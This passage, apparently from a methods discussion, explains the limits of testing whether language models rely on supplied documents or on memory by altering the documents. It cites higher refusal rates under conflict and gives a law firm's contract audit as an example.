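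The hardest limitation to overcome is that altered documents may not show how a model treats documents that agree with its memory, which probably include much of what users supply. The conflict itself can change the model's behavior. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, like Qwen3-8B, declined more ConFiQA questions when the passages were altered. Phi-4's rate rose from 8.5% to 24.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 3.8% to 18.5%. Either the conflict or some flaw in the altered passages made these models decline more often than they would in ordinary use. A conflict might instead make another model attend more closely to the text, if a surprising sentence gets more weight than an expected one. That model would follow most altered documents but still answer largely from memory when the text contained nothing unexpected.

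Editing a document can't show whether the model relies on it or on memory when the two agree, because both lead to the same answer. Testing with facts the model doesn't know avoids a conflict between document and memory, but it also removes the memory the model might have used instead of the document.

How much this matters depends on the claim the auditor has to support. Suppose a law firm wants to know whether the model will report the figure in its contract when that figure is unusual. The firm then cares about cases where memory and contract conflict, because when they agree the answer is the same whichever one the model used. The edits need to resemble the conflicts the firm will meet, such as 45 days in place of the usual 30, in the middle of a long clause, with nothing to draw attention to it. If the firm wants to tell its clients that every citation shows where the answer came from,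 a high follow rate isn't enough, because most citations will be to documents the model may not have needed.
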